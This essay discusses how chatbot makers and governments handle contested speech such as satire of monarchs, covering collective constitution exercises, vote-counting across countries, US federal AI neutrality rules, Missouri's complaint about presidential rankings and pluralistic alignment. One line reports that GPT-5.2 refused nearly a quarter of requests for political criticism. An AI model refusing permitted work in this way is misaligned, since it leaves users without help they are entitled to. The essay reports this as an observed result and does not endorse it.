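Letting users choose what they see works best when an output affects only the person who reads it. A royalist in Brisbane could switch off jokes about monarchs while his neighbour still gets a poem making fun of one. That filter would not satisfy many royalists, because they object to the poem's existence and not just to reading it. Many believers feel the same way about jokes about a prophet.

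The company must still pick the default. OpenAI acknowledges that defaults are powerful, and most people probably never change them. If the default refuses satire about kings, a user who has never opened the settings may conclude that chatbots do not write it.

Letting users choose a chatbot's political outlook could also increase over-trust. A user who sets her chatbot to a conservative or a socialist outlook will get answers that agree with her, and may treat them as independent confirmation of her views. A reminder of the setting beside political answers might help, though notices have a poor record when people already know the information in them. Settings that control tone or offensiveness seem much safer than those that control which facts appear.

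The user in Bangkok gains little, because choosing satire in the menu does not change Thai law, and a record of the choice might even help a prosecutor.

### Asking the public

Companies have experimented with asking the public to help write the default and the fixed limits. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) starts from a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

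Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The software then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion.

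Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, off-topic or unworkable. Anthropic kept the remaining statements that won enough support in both groups and rewrote them as training instructions, such as to prefer the response with the most "balanced and objective information". About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

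Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories that Anthropic tested, with one of the largest improvements on disability. Both models answered opinion surveys more like liberals than conservatives, so replacing the staff's rules with the public's did not remove the political lean. The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company later took a principle on disability rights from it and added that principle to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

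The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted nonsense in the pilots. They also decided which statements were duplicates and how to turn a complaint into an instruction. Anthropic published these and other decisions. It thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same practice questions, some of which had little to do with the public's rules.

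The more serious limit is that the method kept only statements with support in both groups. The constitution therefore left out a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, as well as one that was nearly the opposite. Such a process can find a common minimum, but it cannot settle what a company should do about the king.

Two years later, OpenAI ran a more international exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company compared the two sets of rankings.

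People agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are kinds of expression that cultures also disagree about. Participants therefore largely agreed with OpenAI about honesty and fairness. Every participant could read English, and they judged answers that OpenAI had selected, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how the world would judge the whole document.

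OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility, and it was less willing to change the Model Spec's highest-level rules. Its reviewers considered risks that people ranking single answers would not notice, such as large-scale political persuasion, which is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as binding. But OpenAI made the decisions itself and did not check the final proposals with the members of the public who had taken part.

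### How to count votes across countries

OpenAI focused on preferences that its participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. A company settling a disagreement by vote would have to choose how to count the votes, and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose country A has 60 million people and country B has 40 million. A rule that lets chatbots mock monarchs is acceptable to 80% of people in A and 30% in B. Everyone else would accept a ban, and nobody would accept both. A compromise rule would let chatbots mock monarchs' decisions but not their families. In each country, 55% of people would accept it, including some who would also accept a ban.

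| Rule | Country A | Country B | Pooled by population | Least satisfied country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may mock monarchs | 80% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Chatbots may not mock monarchs | 20% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Decisions only, not family | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Pooled support for the first rule is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. A company that counts every person equally would choose that rule, and 70% of country B would have to live under a rule they reject. The result also depends on the countries' relative populations. If *a* is country A's share of the combined population, pooled support is 30% + 50% × *a*, which exceeds half only when *a* is above 40%. With 30 million people in A and 70 million in B, support falls to 45% and the rule loses its majority, even though opinion within each country is unchanged. In a worldwide count by population, India and China together would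 have more than a third of the votes.

A company could instead pick the rule with the highest support in the least satisfied country, which is the compromise, at 55%. This protects country B from being outvoted, but 45 million people would have a rule they reject, compared with 40 million under the first rule. The method also gives a very small country as much power as a very large one.

The choice of rule also depends on whether the company compares rules or sets a pass mark. If every country had to reach 50% and nobody had thought of the compromise, permission would fail in B and the ban would fail in A. The chatbot would still have to respond somehow when a user asked for the poem. Comparing the two rules would favour permission, because its worst result is 30% and the ban's is 20%.

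Localisation satisfies more people than any single rule here. If A permits the poem and B bans it, 76 million people get a rule they accept, 48 million in A and 28 million in B. The other 24 million are outvoted in their own country. User choice could satisfy many of them, but not those who mind what their neighbours read.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has tried to avoid choosing among viewpoints by requiring the models it buys to have none. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be accurate and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The same principle bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments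 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies to federal purchases and cautions against regulating models in the private market. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as its system prompt, which makes the order closer to a disclosure rule than its title suggests. A company with one main model may still find it simplest to sell everyone the version the government accepts.

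The order defines neutrality in a way that favors one side. It calls DEI an "existential" threat to reliable AI and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into models. Many social scientists study both concepts and would consider a model that avoided them biased.

Later documents are more even-handed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles without the reference to DEI. Agencies must obtain at least a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. They can ask for more, including tests for political bias and details of any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Federal buyers can therefore request some of the information the Oversight Board wants companies to make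 public. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, similarly dropped a mention of DEI from its draft contract clause between March and June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the revised text, and the neutrality principles were one point of dispute, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final language took effect on 19 October, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

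The most concrete version is in the Department of Energy's 2026 letter, which has the same title as the budget office's guidance. By default, a contractor's system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor has to test for this, using *prompt pairs* where feasible. A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in their political direction. For example, a tester might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and one against it, then compare their length, quality and tone. The department can demand corrections at the contractor's expense and withhold payment if the contractor doesn't make them.

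Prompt pairs are a good way to catch crude favouritism, but only if the two requests are equivalent. The clause is also hard to apply to factual disputes. A model that accurately reports that human activity is warming the climate puts the opposing viewpoint at a disadvantage, but giving that viewpoint equal space would break the truth-seeking principle. Applying the clause therefore requires someone to decide first which disputes are about facts.

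The department's neutrality clause makes an exception when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and a request for a satirical poem surely counts. But the model may not mock King Charles on request while refusing to mock the King of Thailand. It could comply by writing both poems or refusing both. GPT-5.2 was even-handed in this sense in the Oversight Board's test, but it still refused nearly a quarter of the requests for political criticism.

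### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In the same month as Trump's order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, accused four companies of failing to be neutral. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey called the request a "straightforward historical question" and the answers deeply misleading, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. He demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and warned that they might have broken the state's consumer-protection law.

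Bailey wanted a chatbot without bias, and he treated its disagreement with him as evidence of bias. People can check whether a president moved an embassy, but they have to use judgment to weigh that against his public remarks or the number of attacks on Jews during his term. A ranking with Trump first would have seemed just as partisan to many other Americans.

Bailey had a better argument about advertising. If a company sells its chatbot as a neutral source, some users will mistake a ranking for a factual finding, and Bailey's phrase "propaganda masquerading as fact" describes a kind of over-trust. But the remedy would be to present the ranking as a judgment and explain the criteria, regardless of who is ranked last.

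In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two First Amendment scholars consider the companies' legal position strong. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago says an official may not threaten a consumer-protection case to change how a company's product describes the president. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thinks this legal protection may not matter much, because companies have political reasons to appease officials even when they would win in court. Any official can use a vague demand for neutrality as a pretext for such pressure, and officials of different parties will push in opposite directions.

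### Three kinds of pluralism

The dispute in Missouri raises the question of what a fair answer would have looked like. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect disagreement instead of settling it:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public will take seriously. Asked to rank the presidents, it would explain how the order changes with the criteria.
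- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or operator specifies, such as that of a Thai royalist.
- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many repetitions, the model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 70% of a country opposes mocking the king, the model opposes it in about 70% of its answers.

Neutrality rules mostly aim for Overton pluralism, while localisation and user choice rely on steering. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results. It is an odd way to answer one person, because they would get an opinion picked more or less at random and would not know that another was nearly as likely.

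Current models are not very good at any of the three. Sorensen and colleagues found that the fine-tuning that turns models into assistants generally made their answers match human populations less well. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models could describe a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they could reproduce it in their own answers. A chatbot might therefore do better to report that a country is divided than to try to match the split in its own answers.

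In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,209 Americans to judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. They report that the models covered, on average, only about 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. A perfect score may not be desirable, since some viewpoints rest on plain errors, and Bailey and OpenAI would define "reasonable" differently. But it seems unlikely that most of the missing viewpoints were unreasonable. Steering can also fail, as when models wrote posts arguing for the side that Princeton's researchers had told them to oppose.

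Of the three, only the steerable model suits the poem. An Overton answer to a request for satire would balance each insult with a compliment, which would hardly be satire. A steerable model would write the satire for a republican and an ode for a royalist. It could give an Overton answer when either of them asked whether Thailand should keep its monarchy, because that user wants help with a question and has not yet chosen a side.
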